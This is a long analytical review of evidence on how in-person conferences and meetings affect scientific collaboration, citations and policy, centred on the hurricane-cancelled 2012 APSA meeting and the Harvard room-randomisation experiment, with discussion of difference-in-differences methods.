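# What face-to-face gatherings add to research collaboration and policy

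## What a gathering could add, and how its effect can be measured

A gathering is an event that brings people together in one place for hours or days, such as a conference, workshop, summit or negotiating session. Researchers go to present their work and look for collaborators. Officials and political leaders go to agree on texts, assess one another and make public commitments. Gatherings take a lot of money and working time, yet de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, found very little direct evidence on whether academic conferences do what their funders hope. The better studies are mostly recent, and many rely on occasions when chance decided who could meet whom.

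An organiser with a budget can hold an event in person, hold it online, or spend the money on something else, such as salaries or research grants. Good results after earlier events don't settle the choice, because she also needs some idea of what the alternatives would have produced.

### Three comparisons

Claims that "meeting matters" can rest on different comparisons. One compares holding a gathering with holding none, as Campos, Leon and McQuillin did in *Lost in the Storm*, using a political science conference that a hurricane cancelled. This kind of estimate combines the effects of everything that happens at an event, from the talks to the dinners, and does not show whether an online event would have provided much of the same benefit.

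Comparing in-person with online gatherings is a narrower test. *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2022) came close to it by studying computer scientists who could all read the papers online, though only some were free to see a given talk. This does not quite match the choice an organiser faces, because the alternative to seeing the talk was reading the paper online, not attending a live online conference.

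Comparing cheap travel with expensive travel measures the effect of all the extra trips people make when fares fall, not only trips to conferences. The economists Christian Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and Patrick Gaulé studied a fall in fares, and the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018) mentions an increase in projects that rely on specialised equipment, which researchers can use when they visit a laboratory but not when they attend a conference in a hotel. Such results are more useful for deciding on travel grants and where to hold an event than for deciding whether to hold one.

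The estimated effect of a gathering depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an in-person workshop leads to ten joint projects. The same people would have started four without any event and nine after a well-run online workshop. The in-person workshop therefore adds six projects compared with no event, but only one compared with the online version. If the extra cost of meeting in person would have paid for two equally good projects, the organiser should hold the workshop online, even though the in-person workshop itself leads to more projects.

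### Four ways in which meeting could matter

Storper and Venables (2003), in *Buzz*, tried to explain why economic activity concentrates in cities. They credited face-to-face contact with four features: it is an efficient way to communicate, it helps with incentive problems, it lets people socialise and learn, and it motivates them. Unlike a city, an event has a timetable and an end, so the list needs adjusting for gatherings. The mechanisms worth separating are search costs, attention, trust and deadlines.

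Search costs are the time and effort needed to find a possible collaborator and judge whether they are suitable. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, in which Boudreau, Brady and colleagues assigned Harvard researchers to rooms at random, lists what a scientist has to find out about a possible partner: whether their skills are complementary, what they are working on now, what funding and equipment they have access to, whether their schedules fit, and whether the two get on. Publication databases hold little of this information. If a gathering works by lowering search costs, new collaborations should appear mainly between people who had not worked together and had few other chances to meet, with little change among colleagues who already share a corridor. A stricter test would give everyone the same directory of names and interests but have only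 some of them meet. If those who met still pair up more often, they learned something from conversation that the directory did not provide.

Boudreau and colleagues also distinguished forming a collaboration from carrying it out. Researchers may be able to carry out a collaboration at a distance even where they could not have formed it that way. If gatherings helped only by lowering search costs, one meeting at the start of a project would be enough.

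A gathering also holds people's attention in a way that a paper or a video does not. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe how this could happen. A researcher largely commits to attending months ahead, the timetable fixes when she will hear a given idea, and once she has sat down, politeness makes it awkward to leave. Evidence for this would be attendees using ideas that they could have read at any time, especially ideas that they had not chosen to hear and heard only because they stayed for the next speaker. Online audiences, who can leave unnoticed, should pick up fewer of these unchosen ideas.

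Trust is harder to measure. Laboratory experiments study it with social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by cheating although everyone does better if nobody cheats. Players who can talk beforehand cooperate far more, and talking in person helps more than exchanging written messages. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) separates three possible reasons: talk might make the other player seem less of a stranger, let players judge whether the other is the cooperative type, or draw out promises that people dislike breaking. In the experiment, communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and the researchers attributed roughly 74% of the rise to judging the other player's type.

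These explanations predict different behaviour. Warmth alone should raise cooperation with everybody, while promises should raise it mainly where somebody has made one. Judging what partners are like should lead people to cooperate more with those who will in fact cooperate and less with the rest.

Diplomacy is a harder case than the laboratory. Holmes (2013) argued in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* that meeting in person works as a signal and makes cooperation more likely. Other theorists of international relations have largely dismissed what leaders say to each other in person as "cheap talk", because leaders have reasons to deceive. The 41 points are a poor guide to the size of any such effect between presidents, who arrive with briefings and staff and have far more at stake than players in a game. Good evidence at that level would be that negotiators predict the other side's conduct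 more accurately after meeting than before. Friendlier statements would be much weaker evidence, since a leader who means to deceive will make them too.

The fourth mechanism is a shared deadline. A fixed date makes authors finish drafts, and a summit brings together the people who must consent to an agreement, when leaving without one would be embarrassing. If a deadline has this effect, finished work or agreements should cluster just before the date. The total over a longer period should also rise, because otherwise the deadline has only sped up work or agreements that would have come anyway.

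Several of the best research designs cannot detect the effect of the deadline that a gathering sets. De Leon and McQuillin, who studied the same cancelled conference as Campos and colleagues, noted that the organisers called it off at less than 48 hours' notice, when participants had already prepared their papers. The estimate may therefore leave out whatever the deadline contributed. In the Harvard experiment, everyone faced the same grant deadline a few weeks after the event, so a comparison between rooms cannot isolate its effect either. An online meeting also has a date, so part of a deadline's benefit may not depend on meeting in person. Still, presence and urgency may reinforce each other. *Is distance dead?* (2017) reported that teammates were more productive when circumstances outside their control put them in the same room, and more so for urgent and complex tasks. It also stressed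 that talking face to face takes time that people could have spent on other work.

### From contact to policy

Whatever the mechanism, a gathering's results arrive in stages. People meet, some begin joint work, and some of that work is published. A government or company may then adopt a policy that draws on it, and someone has to carry that policy out. Slides from the Innovation Growth Lab, which promotes experiments in innovation policy, divide the scientific part alone into ten steps, from having an idea through forming a collaboration and winning funding to publication and citation. They also list ways a project can stop before the end, including null results and papers that stall in the writing.

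A gain at one step can therefore disappear by the next. The projects a gathering adds would not otherwise have started, and they may be less likely to finish than the average project, or more likely if the gathering matched people well. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed the Harvard researchers for years afterwards. They found that sharing a room had made pairs more likely to apply for a grant together, but they found no average rise in those pairs' joint papers.

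Many studies measure only the early outcomes in the chain because those are quick to count. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* assigned 95 early-career scholars to attend a week-long "Innovation Lab" or carry on as usual. Those in the lab reported submitting more grant proposals, which is encouraging, but a proposal is only an early step towards a finding. The trial's main questionnaire asked how ready people felt to collaborate, and both groups scored so near the top that an improvement would have been hard to detect.

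Policy adds more stages at which a meeting's effect can be lost. Ministers can sign a text that their parliaments never pass, and an agency can leave a law unenforced, so a signed declaration does not show that anyone's conduct changed. An official may also change a rule after a conversation that produced no paper, so a meeting that led to no publications may still have affected policy.

### What would have happened otherwise

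The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people or policies without the gathering, or with an online one. Nobody can observe it, so every study has to estimate it from some comparison. Comparing people who attend a conference with people who stay at home is usually misleading, because attendees may be more ambitious, better funded, or already planning to work with someone they expect to see there. This problem is called selection, and it means that those who meet were already more likely to collaborate or agree. Selection also occurs within an event. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that the talks a researcher skips are on average less relevant to her or of lower quality, so she would have made less use of them even if she had attended.

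Random assignment removes selection because ambitious people are no more likely than others to be chosen. When nobody will assign places by lottery, researchers look for a natural experiment, an outside event such as a storm or a new air route that changes who can meet for reasons unrelated to how well they would have done anyway.

Neither method accounts for displacement, in which a new collaboration replaces another that would have happened, so the total does not rise. Many studies compare pairs of attendees who could work together. Suppose Ana meets Ben in her assigned room and writes a paper with him instead of the one she would have written with Chen from the room next door. The comparison counts one more collaboration among people who shared a room and one fewer among people who did not, but the total is unchanged, and science gains only if Ben was the better partner.

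Boudreau and colleagues thought competition between partners was unimportant in their experiment, because collaborations were rare and the rules did not limit how many a person could join. But people still have limited time for collaborations. Campos and colleagues attempted a fuller check, which counts all of a person's papers and co-authors, including those from outside the event.

### Difference-in-differences

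A natural experiment still needs a calculation. The usual one is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

In an invented example of two annual conferences, a storm cancels Conference A in its second year, while Conference B goes ahead in both years. The figures give the share of people on each programme who later write a paper with someone else on the same programme.

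| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference A (cancelled in the second year) | 12% | 11% | −1 point |
| Conference B (held in both years) | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

The effect of the cancellation is (11 − 12) − (13 − 10) = −4 percentage points. Looking only at Conference A would show a drop of one point and make the loss seem trivial. Comparing the two conferences only in the second year would show a gap of two points and miss that A's participants were more likely to collaborate to begin with.

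Researchers usually obtain the same number from a regression, which lets them adjust for other differences between people:

Y = a + c·A + d·T + b·(A × T) + controls + error

Y is the outcome, A equals 1 for Conference A and 0 for Conference B, and T equals 1 in the second year and 0 in the first. With the invented figures and no controls, a is 10, c is 2, d is 3 and b, the effect, is −4. Campos and colleagues used a version of this equation with a separate baseline for each individual, so that someone who appeared on several programmes was compared partly with themselves.

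The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the storm, Conference A would have changed by as much as Conference B did, rising from 12% to 15%. De Leon and McQuillin note that this "parallel trends" assumption could fail if the papers at the cancelled conference were weaker that year for some other reason, while those at the comparison conference were not. If Conference A had been due to rise by only one point, the true loss would be two points instead of four. Researchers can check that the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years and that their members did not change in character, but they cannot check how Conference A would have changed in the year of the storm.

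The size of a percentage change also depends on the baseline. The same four-point difference is a loss of about 27% when measured down from 15% to 11%, but a gain of about 36% when measured up from 11% to 15%.

### Chances to meet and actual meetings

Most of these designs vary only the opportunity to meet. A lottery can assign two scientists to the same room, but they may not talk. Suppose 30% of pairs who share a room have a conversation, 10% of pairs in different rooms also have one, and a conversation raises the chance of a joint project by five percentage points. The rate of joint projects will then differ between the two groups by only (0.30 − 0.10) × 5 = 1 percentage point. Studies of opportunities therefore tend to understate the effect of meeting, because some people who have the opportunity don't meet and some who lack it do.

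Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in meeting rates recovers the five points, provided that sharing a room affects joint projects only through conversation. Lane and colleagues could do this because many participants wore electronic badges that recorded who stood face to face with whom. Their estimates per conversation were about eight times as large as those per shared room. On average, neither effect was distinguishable from zero, so the ratio shows how strong the dilution was but is not evidence of a benefit.

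Studies based on conference programmes have a similar difficulty. Campos and colleagues counted everyone named on the programme, including co-authors who never travelled, and warned that this could make the effect look smaller. But leaving out everyone whose attendance is doubtful removes many co-authors, who are the people most inclined to work in teams.

Someone who wants to know whether conversation changes research needs the effect on people who talked to each other. For an organiser, the average effect across everyone who had the chance to meet is often more useful, because she pays for that chance and some guests won't take it.

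## The political science conference cancelled by a hurricane

The American Political Science Association (APSA) was due to open its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans on 30 August, but cancelled it with less than 48 hours to go because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. It had already published the programme, which names 4,203 people who would have had four days to meet. They had made their plans before the storm began to form off West Africa in mid-August.

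Campos and colleagues compared the APSA meeting with the annual meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association. The two are the largest meetings in the discipline and have almost the same format: four days of panels, most with four papers, a chair and one or two discussants who comment on the papers. The Midwest meeting takes place in April, so a storm in August could not have changed who went. APSA participants are somewhat more experienced, with an average of 1.7 publications in the previous five years compared with 1.0 for Midwest participants, but the difference-in-differences method accounts for gaps that stay constant over time. The sample covers both meetings from 2009 to 2012, a total of eight events and 17,467 people.

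### The missing collaborations

To see who later worked together, the researchers searched about 114,000 working papers and 200,000 journal articles for pairs of names from the same programme. They left out pairs who were already presenting a paper together, and ignored papers that appeared soon after a meeting, because most of the work had probably been done beforehand. For the cancelled meeting, they counted working papers from September 2013 to August 2015 and articles from 2015 and 2016. The count therefore captures new joint work, but it misses books and slower projects.

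Across the eight meetings, 15.6% of participants later co-wrote with someone else on the programme. The cancellation lowered that share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.7 to 4.1 points. This is good evidence that the cancellation reduced co-authorship, but only a rough estimate of how much.

In 2009, only about six in every 100,000 possible pairs of participants worked together. At that rate, the 8.8 million possible pairs on the 2012 programme would have produced some 530 collaborations. A simple difference-in-differences calculation gives a loss of 76 collaborations from the cancellation, or one for every 55 of the 4,203 people on the programme. That is about a seventh of the expected 530, though the true fraction is probably smaller because collaborations had been increasing from year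 to year.

That rate is the starting point for calculating the cost of each extra pair, so its uncertainty matters. When Campos and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of each pair, they estimated about 65 lost pairs, or one for every 65 people, with a confidence interval from almost none to about 130. The estimate also reflects the loss of one conference among several. Many political scientists go to more than one meeting a year, and some who missed each other in New Orleans will have met elsewhere. A field with few other gatherings might lose more from a cancellation.

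The table breaks the result down by type of later co-author. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. The categories overlap because one person can have several co-authors.

| Later co-author on the same programme | Average share | Change after cancellation (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 15.6% | −2.4 | −4.1 to −0.7 |
| At the same institution | 5.8% | −0.9 | −2.1 to +0.4 |
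| At a different institution | 12.1% | −2.2 | −3.8 to −0.6 |
| In the same session | 1.8% | −0.2 | −1.0 to +0.6 |
| In the same theme | 4.9% | −2.5 | −3.8 to −1.1 |
| In a different theme | 12.8% | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.5 |
| A previous co-author | 3.4% | −0.5 | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| A new co-author | 14.1% | −1.9 | −3.5 to −0.2 |

Campos and colleagues concluded that the loss fell on collaborations between institutions. This is less clear in the full sample, where collaboration fell by about 15% of its starting level within institutions and 18% between them. The contrast is sharper among people who were almost certain to attend because the programme named them as a sole author, chair or discussant. Their collaboration between institutions fell by about a quarter, while their collaboration within institutions did not fall. This is the pattern we would expect if conferences lower search costs.

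Co-authorship fell most, proportionally, among people working on the same theme. APSA sorts most of its papers into 52 themes, such as legislative studies or political psychology, and the cancellation roughly halved people's chance of writing with someone whose paper was in their own theme. There was no detectable effect among people in the same session, whereas the Harvard experiment found one among people who shared a room. But so few people write with someone from their own session that a large effect could have gone undetected. The interval includes a fall of one percentage point from a base of 1.8%, or more than half.

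### Fewer papers, or different partners?

The cancellation had no detectable effect on the total number of papers people published. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.01 papers per person over two years, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.03.

The results suggest that participants replaced some collaboration within the programme with collaboration outside it. They each published about 0.024 fewer papers with others on the programme and 0.018 more with people who were not on it, which would make up three-quarters of the loss. The share falls to about three-fifths when people who went to both meetings in the same year are excluded, because their papers count on both sides of the comparison. None of these estimates is distinguishable from zero on its own. The evidence on new co-authors is firmer. Excluding those who went to both meetings, participants found fewer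 new co-authors on the programme, a result very unlikely to be chance, but about as many new co-authors overall.

This result does not prove that conferences add nothing to output, because the loss in papers with fellow participants was only 0.024 per person, well inside the margin of error for total papers. The data are too imprecise to distinguish full displacement from none. But an organiser who counts all 76 pairs as a gain for political science may be overcounting, by a factor of roughly two and a half to four if the point estimates are right.

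Campos and colleagues tested whether the conference led people to better partners by looking at the 3,828 pairs in their data who published an article together. Pairs from the cancelled meeting published in journals about five places lower on a list of 149, and their articles were nine percentage points less likely to appear in the top quarter of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited.

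A gap that wide is surprising when only about one pair in seven or eight went missing. It would mean that nearly all the missing pairs would have published in top journals. The estimates across all possible pairs do imply this, with about 51 fewer pairs having a joint article and about 58 fewer having one in a top-quarter journal. A 2017 draft by Campos and colleagues reported almost no effect on top-quarter articles across all pairs, but its figures for the four quarters of journals do not add up to its total, so the published version deserves more weight. Still, de Leon and McQuillin note that participants produced no fewer papers overall after weighting for quality. Either their other papers made up for the lost ones, or the effect was too small to detect in their whole publication records.

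Conferences could lead to better papers by matching people well or by giving existing teams a chance to talk. To separate the two, Campos and colleagues divided the co-authored papers on the programmes into those with at least two authors almost certain to attend and those with only one. If talking in person improved papers, the cancellation should have hurt the first group more. They found no such difference. However, the comparison of journal quality used only 206 published papers, 59 of them in the first group, so it could have missed a sizeable effect.

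Their other evidence for better matching is about cliques. The clustering coefficient of a researcher is the share of pairs among her co-authors who have also written with each other:

clustering = pairs of her co-authors who have written together ÷ all possible pairs of her co-authors

A researcher's clustering is the share of possible pairs among her co-authors who have written together. If she has four co-authors, and three of the six possible pairs have written together, her clustering is 0.5. A new co-author from outside her circle lowers the figure, while a co-author of one of her co-authors tends to raise it. After every meeting in the sample, clustering among participants fell over the following two years of publications. Among the APSA groups, it fell least after the cancelled meeting (by 0.030, against 0.039 to 0.047 in the earlier years). Campos and colleagues took this as a sign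 that conferences help people find partners outside their cliques.

This is their weakest result. The declines among APSA participants had been getting smaller every year since 2009, and between 2011 and 2012 the figure for the Midwest meeting shrank slightly more than APSA's did. The regression shows a clear effect only when it excludes people who went to both meetings.

### What happened to the papers

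A conference also gives an audience to papers that already exist. De Leon and McQuillin tracked all 12,070 papers on the APSA programmes and, for citations, a random fifth of those at the Midwest meetings. The cancellation lowered a paper's chance of receiving at least one citation within two years by about three percentage points, and within four years by five to six. Only 14.5% of the 2012 papers had a citation after four years, so the meeting would have raised that chance by around 39%.

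The gain is mostly in getting noticed at all, with no clear effect after four years on the chance of reaching five or ten citations. The main estimate also weakens to just under five points, with a margin of error that includes zero, when the researchers restrict the comparison to APSA and Midwest papers with similar authors. It rises to nine points in the full sample when they compare papers by the same author. The estimates are consistently positive, but "about five points" is the middle of a wide range.

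De Leon and McQuillin considered two explanations. In the first, which they call "advertisement", people hear a talk and later cite the paper. In the second, "maturation", the author gets comments and encouragement, then improves and finishes the paper. Advertisement should produce extra citations mainly from people who attended the conference, whereas a better paper should attract citations from everyone.

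In the comparison within authors, a paper's chance of being cited by another participant and its chance of being cited by an outsider both fell by about 45%, which points to maturation. Papers from the cancelled meeting were also less likely to be online two years later, which points the same way because an unfinished paper that is never shared cannot attract citations from anyone.

The two explanations seem to apply to different people. Authors whose earlier work had no citations became about seven percentage points less likely to be cited, with no sign that the missing citations would have come from their own session. Authors who had been cited before lost citations specifically from people in their session, who would have heard them speak. Perhaps newcomers need the comments and established scholars benefit from the audience. But these subgroups are small and the researchers examined many,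 so some differences of this size would turn up by chance.

After cancelling the conference, APSA posted printed programmes to all participants, so they could still find out what others were working on. The citation estimate therefore reflects the value of hearing and discussing papers more than the value of knowing they exist. Citations, like co-authors, can also be displaced. For authors at the ten highest-ranked institutions, the estimated effect of the cancellation was positive, though far from certain, and de Leon and McQuillin raised the possibility that a conference shifts some citations from one author to another.

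### Could something other than the storm explain it?

Departments also hold first interviews with job candidates at APSA's meeting, and the storm cancelled those too. Candidates who missed an interview might have left academia or joined a department that suited them less, and written fewer joint papers as a result. Campos and colleagues found that the same proportion of candidates got academic posts that year as in the years before and after, although slightly more took temporary research posts and slightly fewer got faculty jobs. They also argued that damaged careers would have reduced people's total publications, which did not happen, though total output is too imprecise a measure to rule out a small effect. If some of the missing pairs would have met through interviews, a workshop without a job market should produce fewer new collaborations.

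A boycott could also have biased the comparison. Before the storm, 1,109 academics had signed a petition against holding the meeting in Louisiana, which did not recognise same-sex marriages. Only 30 of them registered. If the absent signatories were unusually collaborative, or often worked with people who did register, the 2012 group would have produced fewer collaborations even without the hurricane. The researchers found that signatories resembled other participants and did not move to the Midwest meeting instead. The 2017 draft contains a more direct check, which showed that people on the 2012 programme had about as many previous co-authors on it as one would expect from other years. The only characteristic that shifted was the share of people with no publications, which was about three percentage points higher than expected. The main estimates adjust for each person's publication record,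 which should remove most of the resulting bias.

Campos and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 69% of participants who were almost certain to attend. The main estimate stayed at 2.4 points, so including co-authors who never travelled had made little difference to it. The estimates for people in the same theme and for new co-authors became smaller and were no longer distinguishable from zero, so those two findings are less certain than the main one.

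The hardest problem to fix is that only one storm occurred, and it cancelled one meeting out of eight. Anything else peculiar to APSA in 2012 would look like an effect of the hurricane, and more data on the same people would not help. The published standard errors treat the participants as thousands of separate observations, so the margins of error above are probably too narrow. The meeting was also unusual in its size and in how many newcomers it attracted, since nearly half of APSA's papers had no author with a recent publication. A small workshop of senior specialists could have quite different effects.

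### Small meetings and long programmes

Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied meetings much closer to that description. The Gordon Research Conferences bring 80 to 150 specialists in one area of natural science to a remote site for a week, with no parallel sessions and afternoons set aside for informal activities. Chai and Freeman obtained attendance lists for 15 biology meetings held between 1992 and 1995 and matched 1,254 attendees with 2,016 biologists who had not gone, based on research topic, years of experience, publications, collaborations and citations. They tracked both groups from five years before the meetings to five years after.

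Matching adjusts only for differences that appear in a publication record, not for a biologist's reasons for applying or an organising committee's reasons for accepting her. Chai and Freeman therefore also used instrumental variables. They predicted each person's attendance from her distance to the venue, her years of experience and how typical her profile was of the meeting, and used the prediction in place of actual attendance. This removes selection bias only if those three things affect collaboration solely by changing how likely people are to attend.

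Attending raised later collaborations with other attendees by 9.4% among people who had never co-written with anyone at the meeting, and by 19.5% among those who had. Collaboration with anyone, attendee or not, rose by a statistically insignificant 2.1%, which again fits a change of partners better than an increase in joint work. Chai and Freeman also found no rise in collaboration between attendees when they analysed the two groups together.

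Chai and Freeman's 9.4% is the change in one plus the number of joint papers, so it is not comparable with the 16% from the hurricane. For someone who would otherwise have written no papers with other attendees, it amounts to roughly 0.09 papers a year, which over two years is several times the loss per person at APSA. But the biologists published 3.6 papers a year on average and the political scientists only 1.3 in five years, so the larger effect is poor evidence that small meetings work better.

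Selection could still account for much of the Gordon result. Experience is a doubtful instrument, since career stage affects how people collaborate whether or not they go to a conference. Distance has a similar weakness because most of the venues were in New England, where many biologists are already near one another. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. Without the instruments, attendance appeared to increase collaboration more than tenfold among people with no earlier ties. Chai and Freeman acknowledge that part of the pattern comes from people using the conference to pursue collaborations they already wanted. They had planned a better test, comparing attendees with people who were accepted but did not come, but the organisers' privacy concerns prevented it.

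The problem is worse in a study of a programme that kept bringing the same people together for decades. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) pays for leading researchers to meet regularly, with small grants for new ideas but little direct funding of research. *Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (Buehler, Daley and Demes, 2024) examined its programme on gravity and cosmology, which began in the mid-1980s. The study paired each of the programme's 93 members with an outside co-author with a similar career length and similar numbers of publications and collaborators. By 2022 the members had formed a much denser network of joint papers than the comparison group. Members' papers from 1996 to 2021 averaged 96 citations each, against 64 for the comparison group.

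The choice of comparison group made a difference in networks almost inevitable. Some of the founders had worked together before the programme began, and they recruited the others. The comparison researchers were never a team, and each was included because of a link to a member, so they had little reason to write with one another. The citation gap is more interesting, but it could reflect talent, because CIFAR set out to recruit outstanding scientists and two people with equally long publication lists can differ greatly in ability. Buehler and colleagues also matched on output over whole careers, including the years after members joined. If the programme made members more productive, this would have paired them with researchers who were stronger to begin with, and the comparison could understate the programme's benefit.

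The results also mix the effects of regular meetings with those of permanent moves, because several members moved to Canadian universities in the early years from places such as Princeton and Cambridge. Two of the three researchers had previously worked at CIFAR. The comparison group did better on some measures, with 1,074 patents citing its papers, compared with 191 for the members.

For recurring meetings, differences in when people attend can provide a better comparison. In *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, Tham (2018) used such differences to study scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. Serving on a panel together led pairs of scientists to cite each other more for up to ten years. A citation takes much less effort than a joint paper and may partly be a courtesy to an acquaintance. But the effect grew with the number of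 times a pair had met, which the cancellation of a single conference could not have shown.

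## Random rooms at Harvard and clashing talks in computer science

The hurricane cancelled a whole conference, while two other studies isolate smaller parts of an event. One looks at scientists who spent an evening in the same room, the other at researchers who were free to see a particular talk. Both measured how similar people's work was, which can help organisers decide whom to bring together.

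### Ninety minutes in the same room

In November 2011, Harvard's centre for clinical research, Harvard Catalyst, offered 15 grants of $50,000 for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Such work needs people who understand the scanners and people who understand the diseases, who usually have different training. Every application had to include someone who had attended one of three evening events in early 2012. The three events had 402 participants in total.

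Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned participants to an evening, avoiding dates they had ruled out, and to one of four rooms. After a half-hour introduction for everyone, each room held two 45-minute poster sessions. Half the people stood beside posters of their own ideas while the other half walked round, and then they swapped. On each poster, the researcher described in a few lines what they wanted to know, why it mattered, and what the project needed to succeed.

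Shortly afterwards, everyone received a booklet with the contact details and posters of all participants from the three evenings. Two people in different rooms therefore had the same written information about each other as two people who had shared a room. Any difference between these pairs must come from sharing a room, either through conversation or because people pay closer attention to a poster when its author is standing next to it.

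Pairs who shared a room were about 75% more likely to submit a joint application than pairs in different rooms (0.28% compared with 0.16%). The table gives the numbers behind those percentages, though the number of pairs in each clinical group is approximate because it comes from rounded shares in the paper.

| Pairs who attended on the same evening | Joint applications, same room | Joint applications, different rooms |
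|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 19 of 6,702 (0.28%) | 33 of 19,962 (0.165%) |
| Same clinical area, such as oncology | 11 of about 820 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 (0.14%) |

Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 112% for the rise, but that is probably too narrow. Their main regression has an estimate of 0.12 percentage points and a standard error of 0.07, which implies a range from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 160%. They describe the result as significant only at the 10% level, though adjusting for the characteristics of each pair strengthens the result slightly. Sharing a room probably did help, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Slides from the Innovation Growth Lab include the same warning, that a small number of collaborations drives the effect.

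Pairs in the same room submitted 19 joint applications. If they had applied together at the same rate as pairs in different rooms, they would have submitted 11, eight fewer.

A 75% rise is large for 90 minutes of posters. It is about a third of the difference associated with working in the same hospital, and it appeared among people who already belonged to one university system and could look each other up in an online database. The absolute gain is tiny, at one extra joint application for every 850 or so pairs who shared a room. But a room of 33 or 34 people contains about 560 pairs, so the gain is roughly two-thirds of an application per room, or one for every 50 participants. The figure per participant is the useful one for an organiser, who pays for participants. It is close to the one lost pair for every 55 people at the cancelled political science meeting, although a joint application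 is a much smaller achievement than a joint paper.

It is less clear that the eight pairs added to the total. A World Bank blog post on the experiment pointed out that whether two people in a room team up can depend on who else is there, since someone with a more exciting project may win one of them over. Such rivalry within a room does not inflate the result, but it is inflated when people team up with someone in their own room instead of someone in another. If the rooms changed only whom people chose, there would have been 52 joint pairs anyway, and the random assignment would have made about six of them pairs within a room instead of across rooms.

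People may also have dropped partners who never came to the event, which the comparison of pairs cannot detect. Two-thirds of the 224 applications included only one participant, so most people applied with colleagues from elsewhere, and a faculty member could lead only one application for a main grant. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications from pairs who had shared a room and pairs who had not, so there is no sign that the rooms produced better ideas.

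As the table shows, sharing a room raised the rate of joint applications only among pairs in the same clinical area. (Boudreau and colleagues say the rate within clinical areas rose from 0.35% to 0.94%, but the second number appears to be the size of the increase.) Perhaps people with a common background can turn a short talk into a proposal quickly, which matters when the deadline is a few weeks away.

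*Colocation and Scientific Collaboration* (Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues, 2012), an early version of the same study, reported that sharing a room had a larger effect on pairs in the same clinical area, pairs that included a woman, and pairs who had written together before. In the published version, only the result for clinical areas remained clear. The sample had just 40 pairs of previous co-authors, and the evidence on former co-authors who shared a room comes from only two of them. The result for clinical areas rests on eleven pairs, which is still a small number.

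### Six years later

Lane and colleagues followed the 306 scientists whose electronic badges had worked and counted the papers that each of 15,817 pairs wrote together from 2013 to 2018. The average effect of sharing a room was indistinguishable from zero, with an interval running from a loss of 0.035 papers per pair to a gain of 0.021. Since the average pair wrote only 0.031 papers, the study could have missed a large proportional effect in either direction.

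The average may hide opposite effects in different groups. Lane and colleagues divided pairs by whether the ideas they had submitted for the event fell in the same clinical area, partly overlapping areas, or entirely different ones. They then estimated the effect of a conversation of at least a minute:

- Pairs with partial overlap wrote about 1.2 more joint papers.
- Pairs from the same area wrote about one fewer, and cited each other about three times fewer.
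- For pairs with no overlap, talking made little difference to either.

Their explanation is competition. Two researchers in the same area want the same grants, and both want to publish first. If a conversation reveals that they are planning similar projects, each has a reason to keep some distance and avoid drawing attention to the other's work. Researchers whose areas overlap only partly can understand each other and still have something different to offer.

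Fewer citations could have a more benign cause. Two people who discover they are about to do the same study might agree to divide the topic. They would then avoid some duplication, and they would have less reason to cite each other because their later papers would have less in common. Lane and colleagues had publication records but no interviews, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

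Competition also does not easily explain the earlier result that pairs in the same clinical area applied for grants together more often after sharing a room. Lane and colleagues suggest that a short deadline favours partners with a common background, while a longer project rewards complementary skills. But among pairs who applied together, those from the same area later wrote more joint papers than those with partial overlap. If sharing a room led more same-area pairs to apply together, one would expect them to write more joint papers, not fewer.

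There are stronger reasons to doubt the results on joint papers. Two ideas could partly overlap only if at least one covered two clinical areas, such as neurology and endocrinology, and only about 4% of ideas did. The roughly 300 partly overlapping pairs therefore each include at least one of about 13 scientists, and only about 80 of those pairs shared a room. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from sharing a room is −0.2 to 2.6 papers.

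A few prolific pairs also wrote most of the joint papers. Lane and colleagues report a mean and standard deviation which imply that the pair behind a randomly chosen joint paper wrote, on average, more than 30 papers together in six years. Such pairs are unlikely to have met at a poster session. If chance split two or three of these pairs between rooms, sharing a room would appear to reduce collaboration even if it had no effect.

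The loss among pairs from the same area is uncertain too. Lane and colleagues give an interval from 0.2 to 1.7 fewer papers, but the standard error in their regression implies an interval that includes zero. Losing a whole joint paper because of a conversation is also implausible, since these pairs wrote only about 0.1 joint papers on average. For citations, the model predicts that pairs from the same area who talked would cite each other −2.2 times, which is impossible.

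These odd numbers come from scaling up the effect of sharing a room eightfold to estimate the effect of a conversation. The badge data imply that about 17% of pairs in the same room talked for at least a minute, compared with about 5% of pairs in different rooms. The unscaled comparison is more believable. Pairs from the same area who shared a room cited each other 0.4 fewer times over six years, with an interval from about 0.1 to 0.7. This is the firmest of the results by clinical area, but it concerns the least important outcome.

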